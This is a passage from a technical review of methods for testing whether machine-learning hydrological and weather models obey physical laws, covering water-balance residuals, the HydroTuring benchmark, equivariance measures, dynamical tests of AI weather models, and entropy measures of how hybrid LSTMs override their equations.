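Kriuk proved that a model's rate of violations does not determine how much accuracy is lost by enforcing the theory, or vice versa, so compliance needs its own tests. Most of these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, so a tester can apply them whether or not the builder encoded the theory.

### Leftovers, residuals and drift

The most direct measure puts a model's outputs into the theory's equation and calculates what is left over. For the reservoir, the leftover on one day is

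leftover = P − E − Q − ΔS

If 10 mm of rain falls and the model predicts 2 mm of evaporation, 5 mm of outflow and a 2 mm rise in storage, 1 mm of water is missing. Dividing the total missing water by the total rain lets modellers compare wet catchments with dry ones.

Violations can cancel when they are added up over time. A model that loses 3 mm of water on Monday and creates 3 mm on Tuesday has a two-day leftover of zero. For their hydrological benchmark HydroTuring, Li and colleagues built a land-surface model whose energy budget is off by +20 watts per square metre from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and by −20 for the rest of the day. Its average error over a day is zero, but it is wrong every hour. Averaging the absolute leftovers separately for day and night reveals the error. Violations also cancelled in a real model, Xinanjiang, a process-based river model from China. Its leftover over a whole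 record was only 2.5% of precipitation, but its water balance failed in 133 of 1,316 individual storms.

A model can also get a leftover of zero by calculating storage as whatever number closes the balance. That number may be negative or exceed what the soil can hold, so a tester has to check that each store stays within its physical limits, as well as checking the sum.

For a physics-informed neural network, the tester should calculate the residual of the differential equation at points that training did not use. The residual is the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation. For example, a false solution of the convection equation can drop from the correct sine wave to zero between two training times and have zero residual at every training point. If the drop lasts 0.002 time units in a run of one time unit, on average about two of 1,000 new random points will fall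 within it, where the residual is in the hundreds, but there is about a one in seven chance that none will. After the drop, the residual is zero even though the solution is wrong, so a residual check also needs a comparison with a reference solution.

Drift is a violation that is too small to notice in a day but builds up over a long run. One of Li and colleagues' deliberately faulty models moves 0.001 mm of water a day from runoff to groundwater. The water balance closes every day, but after 50 years the groundwater has gained 18 mm. Their drift test repeats the same weather for 50 years, so that the stores of a sound model settle, and fails any model whose storage still drifts by more than 0.02% of precipitation over the last five years. With 2.5 mm of rain a day, that limit is 0.0005 mm a day, half the faulty model's error. For a Hamiltonian network, the tester has to track the true energy,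 because the learned energy stays constant by design.

### Changing one input and comparing two runs

A model that ignores an input can pass all of these checks. Suppose a reservoir model evaporates 2 mm every day whatever the temperature. Its water balance closes and its storage stays in range. A paired behavioural test can detect the missing temperature response. The tester runs the model twice with the same rain and the same starting storage, makes the air 3 °C warmer in one run, and compares the outflows.

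The theory may predict that the comparison will show no change, as when the tester shifts every date in the record by 28 years. It may predict a direction, such as less runoff when the air is warmer and the rainfall is the same. It may also limit the size of the change, since 50 mm of extra rain cannot produce 60 mm of extra runoff. Size matters because a model that doesn't respond at all will pass a test that only looks for changes in the wrong direction. Jiang and colleagues' count of student-office temperatures that moved in the wrong direction had this weakness.

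In one of HydroTuring's paired tests, people withdraw 380 mm of water from a catchment over ten years. The withdrawal changed no term in the water budget in 20 of the 27 models that Li and colleagues could score. Many of these models probably have no way to represent a withdrawal, so the failure may reflect limited scope more than faulty physics. Anyone planning irrigation with them would still need to know about it, and a water balance computed without the withdrawal would not reveal it.

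### How HydroTuring works

HydroTuring contains 37 tests, called probes: 24 of mass conservation, 7 of energy and 6 of momentum. Eighteen of them compare two or more runs. The model runs in a sealed software container without network access. It reads a weather file and a description of the catchment, and writes out whatever flows and stores it can. It never receives the pass limits. The benchmark generates the weather when the test starts, so a model cannot have memorised the case, and records the random seed so that anyone can repeat it. Each test uses at least three seeds, and a model has to pass on all of them.

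The basic water-balance test runs as follows:

1. The benchmark generates a year of daily weather for the model to settle, then ten more years for scoring, usually for an invented catchment of 250 km² whose soil can hold 320 mm of water.
2. The model returns its daily precipitation, evaporation and runoff, and the water in its soil, snow and plant canopy.
3. The benchmark adds up the leftover over the ten years, which must not exceed 5% of precipitation.
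4. It checks that every store stays within its physical range, that evaporation never exceeds what the air could take up, that runoff is between 2% and 98% of the rain and varies over time, and that the model reports the rain it received.
5. It repeats all this for four more seeds.

The extreme-rain test is a paired one:

1. The benchmark generates a weather record and runs the model on it.
2. It runs the model again with the largest storm 2, 5 and 10 times as big and everything else unchanged.
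3. It divides the extra runoff by the extra rain. The share must be between 0.10 and 1.05, and runoff must never fall as the storm grows.
4. It repeats this for two more seeds.

Li and colleagues check the tests on 77 reference models, of which 18 obey the relevant law exactly and 59 each have one deliberate defect. A test enters the benchmark only if its exact models pass and its broken models fail on the criterion that targets their defect. One broken model, the bucket that loses 15% of its water, has an NSE of 0.93 for river flow but failed the balance in step 3 on all 20 seeds. A model that evaporates all its rain closes its balance but fails on runoff in step 4.

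Among these reference models, the exact ones close the water balance to within rounding error, and the leaky one misses by 15%. The worst of the 22 evaluated models that reported a leftover missed by 2.5%, so any limit between 2.6% and 15% would give the same results as the chosen 5%. The extreme-rain limit separates models less cleanly. A broken model that caps runoff at 25 mm a day passed on 4 of 10 seeds, though it would pass on all three of those seeds chosen at random only 3% of the time.

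### What the models passed and failed

The first release, in November 2026, covers 32 models. The table splits the AI-based models by type, because five of the seven are the same mass-conserving perceptron saved at different stages of training.

| Models | Tests passed / scored | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 exact reference models | 74 / 74 | 100% |
| 22 process-based models | 302 / 398 | 76% |
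| 7 AI-based models | 98 / 133 | 74% |
| – mass-conserving perceptron, 5 stages | 78 / 101 | 77% |
| – differentiable HBV river model | 15 / 21 | 71% |
| – flood-forecasting LSTM | 5 / 11 | 45% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the similar rates, 76% and 74%, that the type of model does not predict physical consistency. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three distinct AI-based models, one of which accounts for three quarters of the scored results. Process-based models also vary widely, from 7 of 22 tests to 21 of 22.

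Every evaluated model stayed within the 5% limit for the whole-record water balance in all tests. The failures came from responses to changed inputs and from stores or flows outside their physical range. The five stages of the perceptron closed the balance to within 0.001% of precipitation, as their structure guarantees, but all failed other tests, ranging from two failures for the version from training pass 27 to six for the version from pass 2,707. For a 60 mm storm, the later version predicted 2.3 mm less runoff from a wetter catchment than from a drier one. The differentiable HBV model, which keeps its physical equations, produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain in one run.

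The LSTM is a flood-forecasting network whose trained weights are public. It outputs only river flow, so just 11 of the 37 tests applied to it. It failed six of them.

| Test | LSTM's result | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same weather in hourly and in daily steps | Runoff differs by 73.8% of precipitation | At most 10% |
| Largest storm up to 10 times bigger | 35 of 526 mm of extra rain runs off (7%) | At least 10% |
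| Two years without rain | Constant runoff of 0.3 mm a day | Runoff declines |
| Air 3 °C warmer or cooler | Runoff changes by 0.088 mm per mm of change in evaporative demand | At least 0.10 |
| Snow falls as rain instead | Runoff changes by 8.4% of that rain | At most 5% |
| 120 mm of rain added on one day | Later runoff falls 0.18 mm a day below the unchanged run | No decrease |

The LSTM passed the test that a storm must not affect predictions for earlier days, because an LSTM steps forward through time. Its predicted runoff also settled to a steady value under constant weather and was higher for wetter ground.

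Some of the six failures are more serious than others. The extreme-rain result agrees with the output ceiling that Baste and colleagues found in their Swiss LSTMs, and soil that holds 320 mm cannot absorb 491 mm. The warming response was in the right direction on every seed but fell short of the required 0.10 on three of five. No conservation law sets that threshold, and in a very dry catchment runoff would barely change because there would be little extra water for warmer air to evaporate. The hourly failure occurs because the network has no input for step length and treats each hourly rate as a daily total, so it may be due more to using the network outside its purpose than to a flaw in its hydrology.

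Bad behaviour on the invented catchment could also mean either that the LSTM violates physics or only that the catchment is far from its training data. The LSTM learned from real rivers, and Li and colleagues had to derive or assume some of its usual inputs, including radiation and air pressure. The choice of inputs can decide a verdict. In an early run of the differentiable HBV model, one reasonable way of filling in a missing description of seasonality reduced the variability of its runoff from 1.1 to 0.07 and changed two verdicts.

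### The strict rule and the missing results

A model passes HydroTuring overall only if it passes every test that can score it. Li and colleagues argue that a model that leaks water in one regime does not conserve water, and that a combined score of 0.8 would not show which law was violated. The rule works well for leaks but is harsher on near misses, such as a response of 0.099 where the minimum is 0.10, so the benchmark also records the measured size of every violation.

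When results are missing, the rule also favours models that report little. Of the 1,184 pairs of model and test, 579 (49%) have no score, mostly because the model does not report a variable that the test needs. Scores are missing for 30% of the pairs for mass, 84% for energy and 82% for momentum, so the pass rates mainly describe water. Two models passed everything with only one scored test each. A model that also reported evaporation and storage would be more useful to anyone checking it but could fail more tests, so the number of scored tests matters as much as the pass rate.

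Fresh weather stops a model from memorising cases, but a builder can still tune the model to the published rules. To guard against this, testers can add private tests to the benchmark. Li and colleagues also suggest using the tests to choose among versions of a model saved during training, which is sensible, but the tests are then no longer an independent check on the chosen version.

### Measuring a learned symmetry

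A symmetry is another prediction about paired runs. To check it for rotation, a tester rotates the input, runs the model, rotates the output back and compares it with the original output. The answer depends on which rotations the tester tries. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* avoids that choice by measuring how fast the output departs from the symmetry as the rotation begins:

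Lf(x) = d/dt [ g_t⁻¹ f(g_t x) ], evaluated at t = 0

Here g_t is a transformation of size t, such as a rotation by an angle t, and g_t⁻¹ undoes it on the output. The derivative is zero if the model f is equivariant.

Suppose springs pull a weight towards the centre of a table with the same strength in every direction, so the force at position (x, y) is (−x, −y). A network has learned (−x, −1.1y) instead. At (1, 0) it predicts the correct force, (−1, 0), so an ordinary accuracy check there would find no error. Rotating the position by 0.01 radians moves it to about (1, 0.01), where the network predicts (−1, −0.011). Rotating that force back by the same angle gives about (−1, −0.001), whereas the true force would return to (−1, 0). Dividing the difference of −0.001 in the second component by the angle of 0.01 gives a Lie derivative of (0, −0.1).

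To summarise a model in one number, the method averages the squared length of the derivative over many inputs and divides by the number of outputs. At this point, that is 0.01/2 = 0.005. The derivative also follows the chain rule. For a layer h followed by a layer f,

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + Df · (Lh)(x)

where Df is the matrix of f's ordinary derivatives. A layer's contribution is its own violation, enlarged or shrunk by the layers after it, which is how the method traced violations to aliasing in particular layers. On 410 image classifiers, the more accurate models had smaller errors under shifts. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same weights at every position, had no advantage over transformers.

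If the derivative is zero for every direction of rotation and every input, the symmetry holds for rotations of any size. In practice, the tester samples some inputs and finds small values instead of zeros. The measure also does not test symmetry under reflection, because no series of small rotations turns an object into its mirror image.

*Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation* (2024) adds the measure to the training loss as a penalty on individual layers. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts it to networks that should work the same way at any sampling frequency.

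Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, replace the derivative with an average over all rotations and measure how much the back-rotated outputs vary around their mean. For the network with the faulty springs, at a distance of 1 from the centre, the typical variation is 0.05 on a force of about 1.05. They applied the measure to a transformer that had learned rotation only from randomly rotated training data and that predicts the energy of groups of atoms and the forces on them. The median ratio of symmetry error to total error was 10% for energy and 31% for forces. If the symmetry error and the rest of the force error add as squares, removing the symmetry error would cut the total by only about 5%.

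They also found that testing only for symmetry can favor an untrained network over a trained one. Early in training, the network's predictions of internal stress were close to zero, and zero is the same after any rotation, so its symmetry error was low. The error rose as the network learned to predict the stress.

Rotation tests can use broken reference models too. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) rotates a cluster of 13 atoms eight times at random and requires the energy and forces to agree within a small tolerance. It demonstrates the test on a broken model with an extra energy term that depends on the cluster's orientation in the laboratory. The extra forces still derive from an energy, so checking for energy drift would probably not reveal the flaw.

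### Disturbing an AI weather model

Meteorologists know from theory and observation how the atmosphere reacts to some simple disturbances. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, used four of them to test Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on the ERA5 record of past weather without any built-in equations. They started from a seasonal average of the atmosphere. Pangu-Weather would normally change such a state, so at each step they subtracted the change that it makes to the average alone:

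x(next) = N(x) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

N is the model, x̄ is the average state, and f is an optional steady disturbance, such as heating. Nothing changes without a disturbance, so any change is a response to one.

In their hardest test, they created an area of low pressure about 5 km above the North Pacific and left the wind unchanged. In the real atmosphere, air starts to flow into such a low, and the Earth's rotation turns it until it blows around the low, a state called geostrophic balance. Meteorologists describe the depth of a low by how far a surface of constant pressure dips, which was 100 m at the start of this test.

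| Time | Strongest wind | Direction | Dip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 5 m/s | Into the low | 89 m |
| 3 hours | 10 m/s | Still inward, turned clockwise | 74 m |
| 6 hours | – | Nearly around the low | 58 m |

At that latitude the Earth's rotation turns a swinging pendulum through a quarter circle in about nine hours, so the timing is plausible. In another test, weak low-pressure areas over the tropical Atlantic died out, while those deeper than about 5 hPa grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all water vapour from the starting conditions of a run that had produced a hurricane, the storm decayed. The effects of a local disturbance spread outwards at realistic speeds, although the researchers had expected them to reach the whole globe at once because nothing in the training prevents that.

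Hakim and Masanam conclude that Pangu-Weather encodes realistic physics, but their comparison with published results was mostly qualitative, and they did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) compares two other neural networks, SFNO and GraphCast, with a physics-based model. A small disturbance there sent out a gravity wave, a ripple in the air. The wave was weak in SFNO and absent in GraphCast, although the pattern near the disturbance looked similar in all three. A master's thesis at Indiana University, *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026), repeated and extended the Pangu-Weather experiments on several models. All of them moved towards geostrophic balance, but most produced at least one unrealistic feature in experiments where waves should grow.

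One of the harder later tests was whether AI weather models reproduce the very fast growth of tiny disturbances in the real atmosphere, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found no AI model that reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast growth, and in the others it came only from numerical noise. A test that checked only the direction of change would have wrongly passed the second group.

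The results also vary between models. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four AI models perfect values of one variable, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast. In two models, the correction sensibly improved other variables, even in the tropics. The other two needed more development.

Direct measures of balance can also be distorted because AI models produce smoother fields than ERA5. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) compared how closely the wind follows geostrophic balance in three models and in ERA5. One model, ArchesWeather, looked much more balanced than ERA5, but most of the difference disappeared once ERA5 was smoothed to the same level of detail.

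In *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models*, Höver, Klöwer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respect symmetries of the whole planet. They swapped north and south, swapped east and west, or rotated all the data halfway around the globe, keeping the physics consistent each time. A model that had learned general laws would return the same forecast, flipped or rotated to match. Both the purely data-driven and the hybrid models failed, giving unphysical results. Höver and colleagues infer that the models probably learned relationships tied to particular places. That would also explain how a model could respond realistically to a low over the North Pacific, where the training data contain many lows.

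### What a pass leaves open

A model can pass every test and still violate a physical law under conditions the tests did not cover. One of HydroTuring's broken models leaks only outside the range of conditions for which it was built. Li and colleagues calculate that dividing six weather and storage variables into ten levels each gives a million combinations, of which forty years of daily data can cover at most 1.5%. The water-balance test, with ten scored years and five seeds, could cover at most 1.8%. Many of the combinations never occur in nature, and a smooth model does not need a test in each one, but the untested part is still large.

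Different mechanisms can also give the same response. Wi and Steinschneider's LSTM for the Great Lakes would pass a test that only requires river flow to fall in a warmer climate. Their second test, which used the same warming but a different estimate of evaporative demand, suggested that the network was relying on temperature alone.

A model can compute the reservoir's outflow from the previous day's outflow and weather without calculating storage. Given the same starting outflow, it matches the reservoir equations on every possible weather record, so no experiment on weather and outflow alone can distinguish the two.

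## Measuring whether the network overrides the theory

Behavioural tests treat a hybrid model as one unit, so they can show that its runoff responds wrongly to a storm, but not whether the equations or the network caused the error. A hybrid can also pass these tests even when its equations no longer work as the builder intended, for example when an LSTM sets k each day to whatever value gives the right outflow from the reservoir. Hydrologists have looked for this kind of overriding by giving the LSTM equations that are obviously wrong and by measuring how much the LSTM's internal numbers vary.

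### Replacing the river model with nonsense

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, trained hybrids on river records from Great Britain and tested them on 669 catchments over eleven later years. An LSTM with 64 hidden states read the rain, temperature and evaporative demand, along with fixed properties of the catchment such as its soil. For each day it then set all the parameters of a river model, within ranges that the team had chosen in advance. The team tried three river models:

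- The sensible model is a simplified version of HBV. It has a snow store, a soil store and three stores that drain to the river at different speeds, with eight parameters in all.
- The bucket is a single reservoir with Q = S/k and a second parameter that scales evaporation.
- The Nonsense model sends all rain and snowmelt into the deep groundwater store first, then into an intermediate store, and only then up into the soil, where it evaporates or runs into the river. It has no fast path for storm water.

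The table gives the median NSE of each river model with constant parameters and with daily parameters from the LSTM. The last column gives the median correlation between the hybrid's stored water and a separate estimate of soil moisture.

| Model | NSE, constant parameters | NSE, daily parameters | Correlation with soil moisture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
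| Nonsense model | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| LSTM alone | – | 0.87 | – |

With daily parameters, the bucket overtook the sensible model and came within 0.01 of the LSTM alone. The Nonsense hybrid scored higher than the sensible model with constant parameters in 60% of the catchments. On 60 catchments with little human influence, where a river model should perform best, the order was much the same, with 0.88 for the LSTM and the bucket hybrid, 0.87 for the sensible hybrid and 0.82 for the Nonsense hybrid. A good score is therefore weak evidence about the equations inside a hybrid of this kind, and the team advises against choosing between rival theories by comparing the skill of such hybrids.

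The equations still had some effect. The Nonsense hybrid scored 0.07 lower than the LSTM alone, partly because training pushed the drainage times of its first two stores to the lowest permitted values. Wider ranges might have raised its score. The sensible hybrid had a negative NSE in 44 catchments, compared with 3 for the LSTM. In 37 of those 44, the sensible model with constant parameters also did especially badly, which suggests errors in the rainfall or evaporation data that an LSTM can learn to correct but a hybrid that conserves water cannot.

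A referee proposed an even simpler control, Q = c × P, in which the LSTM chooses c each day. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues replied that this would very likely match the LSTM alone, so the LSTM already covered the case. That seems doubtful if P is the same day's rain, because outflow would then be zero on dry days whatever c was. Rivers keep flowing between storms, and the bucket allows for this by holding water over from wet days, so it does constrain the model, though very weakly.

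### Why matching soil moisture is weak evidence

Builders of hybrids often defend the equations by comparing a quantity inside the model with data not used in training. All three hybrids passed such a check against soil moisture. The sensible hybrid's soil store had a median correlation of 0.86 with soil moisture, compared with 0.82 for the model that has no separate soil store and 0.85 for the one in which water reaches the soil last. The sensible model also scored 0.86 with constant parameters, so the LSTM had not improved this correlation.

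The likely reason is that every model receives the same rain and evaporative demand, so almost any simulated soil store that fills and drains will follow roughly the right pattern. As a referee pointed out, correlation is an especially weak measure for anything with a yearly cycle.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether the amounts are right. Suppose the true reservoir holds 100 mm with k = 20 days, and a hybrid's store always holds half as much water with k = 10 days. Their outflows are always equal, at 5 mm on the first day, and the two stores are perfectly correlated. If 10 mm of rain falls that day and 2 mm evaporates, the true store rises by 3 mm. The hybrid's store rises by only 1.5 mm, so its evaporation must be 10 − 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 mm, which is 75% too high.

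The soil data also were not measured but came from ERA5-Land, a model's reconstruction of past land conditions. It gives soil moisture at four depths, and the team reported the layer from 28 to 100 cm because all the models correlated best with it. Comparing amounts of water, or departures from the usual seasonal pattern, would be a harder test.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also examined the daily parameters. In one catchment, the soil parameters of the sensible hybrid rose in dry seasons and fell in wet ones, which could reflect real changes in how the ground drains. In another, where the LSTM had raised the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, a gain about four times as large as in the first, most of the parameters they examined changed sharply from day to day. The team attributes these rapid changes to the LSTM compensating for processes that the equations leave out. If so, the amount of variation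 might measure how badly the equations fit.

### Entropy as a measure of variation

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, turned this idea into a number. If the equations were perfect, constant parameters would be enough and the LSTM would have nothing to adjust. The worse the equations, the more the LSTM would have to vary its output to predict the flow. They measured the variation with differential entropy, which, unlike a standard deviation, takes the whole shape of a distribution into account:

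H(X) = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of the quantity X, and the entropy is in nats because the logarithm is natural. More negative values mean less variation. If a parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and takes every value in that range equally often, its density is 1 and its entropy is zero. If its values are spread evenly over only a tenth of the range, its density there is 10 and its entropy is −ln 10 ≈ −2.3 nats. If it never changes, its entropy is minus infinity.

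Nobody knows the density p, so the team estimated entropy from the distances between neighbouring data points. Suppose there are 1,000 daily values of a parameter, and the tenth-nearest neighbour of one value is 0.005 away. Ten of the 1,000 values then lie in an interval 0.01 wide, so the density is about 10/(1,000 × 0.01) = 1. If the neighbour were only 0.0005 away, the density would be 10. Averaging −ln(density) over all the points gives the entropy. The general formula, for N points in d dimensions, is

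H ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(m) + ln c + (d/N) × sum over points of ln r

where r is the distance from a point to its m-th nearest neighbour and c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The function ψ, called the digamma function, is close to a logarithm and corrects the bias that plain logarithms would introduce.

### A reservoir with a known answer

The team first tested the method on a system they had made up. They took the rain and evaporative demand of five British catchments and ran them through a single reservoir with

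dS/dt = P − Q − αE
Q = S^β / k

where E is the evaporative demand, α = 0.8, β = 1.2 and k = 24. The resulting flow served as the "observations". They then trained an LSTM alone and a series of hybrids on it, each with ten hidden states, and averaged the results over five random starts. All the models fitted the flow almost perfectly, so skill could not distinguish them.

The hybrid with the true equations recovered all three values, and its daily parameters hardly changed. The hybrids with the wrong equations reached the same skill by varying their parameters. One of these used the linear rule Q = S/k, with an overflow once storage passed a limit. To reproduce the true outflow with a linear rule, k has to equal 24/S^0.2, which is 15.1 days when the reservoir holds 10 mm and 9.6 days when it holds 100 mm. The LSTM approximated this by raising k at low flow and lowering it at high flow.

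| Equations in the hybrid | Daily parameters after training | Entropy of the hidden states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true reservoir | Almost constant at 0.8, 1.2 and 24 | Lowest of all |
| The true reservoir plus a minimum storage for outflow | Almost constant, with the minimum at zero | Below the LSTM alone |
| One linear reservoir with an overflow | k changes with the flow | Above the LSTM alone |
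| Two linear reservoirs in a row | Both drainage times change with the flow | Highest of all |

The last column refers to hidden states because the entropy of the parameters gave the wrong order. It made the reservoir with the unnecessary minimum storage look better than the true one, because the models have different numbers of parameters. If the parameters vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, their entropies add up, and each contributes 1.42 + ln σ, where σ is its standard deviation. A parameter with σ = 0.001 contributes 1.42 − 6.91 = −5.5 nats. Adding an idle parameter like this therefore lowers the total and can make a model look better.

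The hidden states avoid this problem because every LSTM in the comparison has the same number of them, and each always lies between −1 and 1. They also allow a comparison with an LSTM that has no equations. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues reason that if the equations supply part of the prediction, the hidden states should vary less than in the LSTM alone, and if the equations hinder it, they should vary more. With four more hybrids included, the hidden states varied less than in the LSTM alone in every hybrid that could reproduce the true reservoir, and more in every hybrid that could not.

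The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The flow data contained no measurement errors, and the true equations were among the candidates. The team also chose ten hidden states because that was the smallest number at which all the models did equally well. None of these conditions holds for real rivers.

### Entropy on 671 British catchments

For the real test, the team reused the three river models from the 2024 study, with newly trained networks of 64 hidden states, and computed the entropy separately for each of 671 catchments. The median was −151.2 nats for the LSTM alone, −128.2 for the Nonsense hybrid, −113.1 for the sensible hybrid and −111.0 for the bucket hybrid. The LSTM alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of the catchments, and all four models ranked in the same order as their medians in 67%.

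The sensible hybrid had the lowest entropy in only 8 catchments. In 11 catchments, all three hybrids had lower entropy than the LSTM alone. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that the hybrids predicted well because the LSTM compensated for the equations, which mostly made the task harder.

*Author's response* (Álvarez Chaves, 2025) reports two individual catchments where the sensible hybrid had both a higher NSE and a lower entropy than the LSTM alone, as a hydrologist would hope. In one, the NSE was 0.957 against 0.935 and the entropy was −128.6 against −121.3. The sensible model with constant parameters already had an NSE of 0.926 there, so the equations suited the catchment and the LSTM had little to add.

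### How the LSTM bypassed the stores

The team explained the Nonsense hybrid's low entropy by plotting its stores and parameters in catchment 73014, where it had the lowest entropy of the four models. Hardly any of the original structure was still working.

The first store, for deep groundwater, held an almost constant amount of water because the LSTM adjusted the store's drainage to match its inflow. The store therefore had almost no effect on the flow passing through it. For example, if it holds 100 mm and 10 mm arrives, setting k to 10 days releases 10 mm.

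The soil store has a maximum capacity, and any water above it spills out at once. The LSTM raised and lowered this capacity with the store's contents, so the store was always nearly full and new water spilled straight into the river. The capacity averaged 83.5 mm, compared with 398.6 mm when the team fitted the model with constant parameters.

The remaining structure behaved like a single store with a delay, because water still needed a day to move from each store to the next. This is closer to the bucket than to the Nonsense model, and arguably a more reasonable description of a catchment. It also fits Wang and Gupta's finding that river models gain little accuracy from having more than two stores.

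The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the sensible hybrid. In catchment 73014 the LSTM left the deep groundwater store unused and sent most of the water through the fast store. The predicted flow was almost the same as that of the sensible model with constant parameters, which already predicted flow well, so comparing the two flow records would not have revealed that the deep store was unused.

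### What the entropy does not settle

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues state that low entropy does not show that a hybrid follows its equations, and give the Nonsense hybrid as an example. They recommend reading the entropy together with plots of the daily parameters. Low entropy with nearly constant parameters suggests that the equations suit the catchment. If the parameters instead vary with the contents of a store, low entropy suggests that the LSTM has changed the equations into a form it can use more easily.

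The *Author's response* to the referees, from November 2025, still describes low entropy as a sign that the equations represent the physics adequately and constrain the hybrid. The published paper is more cautious, and the results support its wording.

In the published reviews, an anonymous referee objected that "Entropy measures variability, not correctness." For example, parameters may need to vary because the rainfall data are noisy, even if the equations are right. If one component of a river model is badly wrong, the network may learn to give it almost no weight and send the water another way, and the entropy may fall. Álvarez Chaves (2025), in *Reply to RC2*, agreed that bypassing a component would not make the model more realistic, but argued that finding out which components a network bypasses is useful in itself. That is a fair defence of the plots, which show where the bypass is,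 but not of the entropy alone, which doesn't show this.

The referee also asked what happens if the LSTM may change only one parameter. The team tested this with the sensible model, letting the LSTM vary only the exponent that controls how much water leaves the soil and holding the other seven parameters constant. The entropy was clearly higher than with all eight parameters free, and the skill was only slightly better than with none free. The team attributes this to the LSTM having to correct the whole model through one parameter. But an LSTM that controls one parameter has much less power to override the equations than one that controls eight. Since the entropy rose when overriding became harder, it cannot be a measure of how much overriding has taken place.

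Entropy is also harder to interpret when the models differ in skill. In the made-up example, all the models predicted equally well, so a difference in entropy could only mean that they reached the same result in different ways. The team acknowledges that the models did not predict equally well on the real catchments. At the extreme, an LSTM that had learned nothing and always gave the same parameters would have an entropy of minus infinity, the best possible value.

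In the 2024 study, the Nonsense hybrid had the lowest skill of the three hybrids, followed by the sensible one and then the bucket. Their median entropies in the 2026 study rise in the same order, so the LSTM in the Nonsense hybrid may have varied less partly because it corrected less. Álvarez Chaves (2025), in *Reply to RC1*, suggested that future work could combine skill and entropy, but the published paper leaves open how to do it.

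A simple comparison of skill gives a different ranking from the entropy. In the 2024 figures, letting the LSTM set the parameters raised the median NSE by 0.08 for the sensible model, 0.27 for the bucket and 0.29 for the Nonsense model. By this standard, the sensible equations needed by far the least help, as a hydrologist would expect.

The team also applied the entropy to another type of hybrid, in which an LSTM receives the output and stores of a finished river model as extra inputs. The LSTM can ignore the river model, so there is no structure to override. The sensible model and the bucket made little difference to the typical entropy. The Nonsense model's output lowered it in close to 80% of the catchments, and the team could not say why. A chain of three stores smooths and delays the rain, and the result may be a convenient input for a network whatever the stores are meant to represent.

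### The scale of the hidden states

The referees Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang asked whether the results depended on the size of the LSTM. Álvarez Chaves conceded that the absolute values do, but replied that the ranking of four models was the same with five hidden states. To guard against this, the team compares only LSTMs with the same architecture. This controls for the number of hidden states but not for their scale, which strongly affects the entropy.

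If every value of a quantity in d dimensions is multiplied by a factor a, all the distances between points are multiplied by a as well, and

H(aX) = H(X) + d ln a

Halving all 64 hidden states therefore lowers the entropy by 64 × ln 2 ≈ 44.4 nats, which is more than the 40.2-nat gap between the medians of the LSTM alone and the bucket hybrid. The next table gives the factor by which one would have to stretch every hidden state of the LSTM alone to produce each observed gap.

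| Model | Median entropy (nats) | Gap from the LSTM alone | Equivalent stretch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM alone | −151.2 | – | – |
| Nonsense hybrid | −128.2 | 23.0 | 1.43 |
| Sensible hybrid | −113.1 | 38.1 | 1.81 |
| Bucket hybrid | −111.0 | 40.2 | 1.87 |

The difference between the sensible hybrid and the bucket, 2.1 nats, corresponds to a change of only 3% in scale.

Rescaling an LSTM's hidden states need not change its predictions. The last layer multiplies the states by weights, so halving the states and doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged. The hidden states also feed into the next day's calculation, but the weights there can double too.

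The only step that can't be rescaled exactly is the one that produces the hidden states. Each state is the content of a memory cell, squeezed to between −1 and 1, times an output gate between 0 and 1. Lowering the constant term inside the gate by ln 2 nearly halves small gate values, from 0.10 to 0.053 and from 0.05 to 0.026, but only reduces a value of 0.90 to 0.82. Two LSTMs can therefore make nearly the same predictions with entropies more than 40 nats apart, provided that their output gates are mostly close to 0.

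Whether training produces such differences is unknown, but there is a reason to expect some. The standalone LSTM maps its hidden states to one number, the flow, whereas the hybrids map theirs to two to eight parameters, each confined to a fixed range. Training does not force the hidden states to the same scale in both cases.

The consistency across catchments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team trained each type of model on many catchments together, and a single set of weights produces all of a model's entropies. If the bucket hybrid's LSTM happened to have larger hidden states, its entropy would tend to be higher in nearly all 671 catchments. Training each model from several random starts would show how much of the gap is due to chance, but it would not remove a difference in scale that comes from the output layer.

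The estimator may also distort the result. Eleven years of test data give about 4,000 points in 64 dimensions, and the hidden states change gradually from day to day, so the nearest neighbours of one day's state are probably often those of the days just before and after. The estimate would then depend on how fast the states change as well as how widely they are spread.

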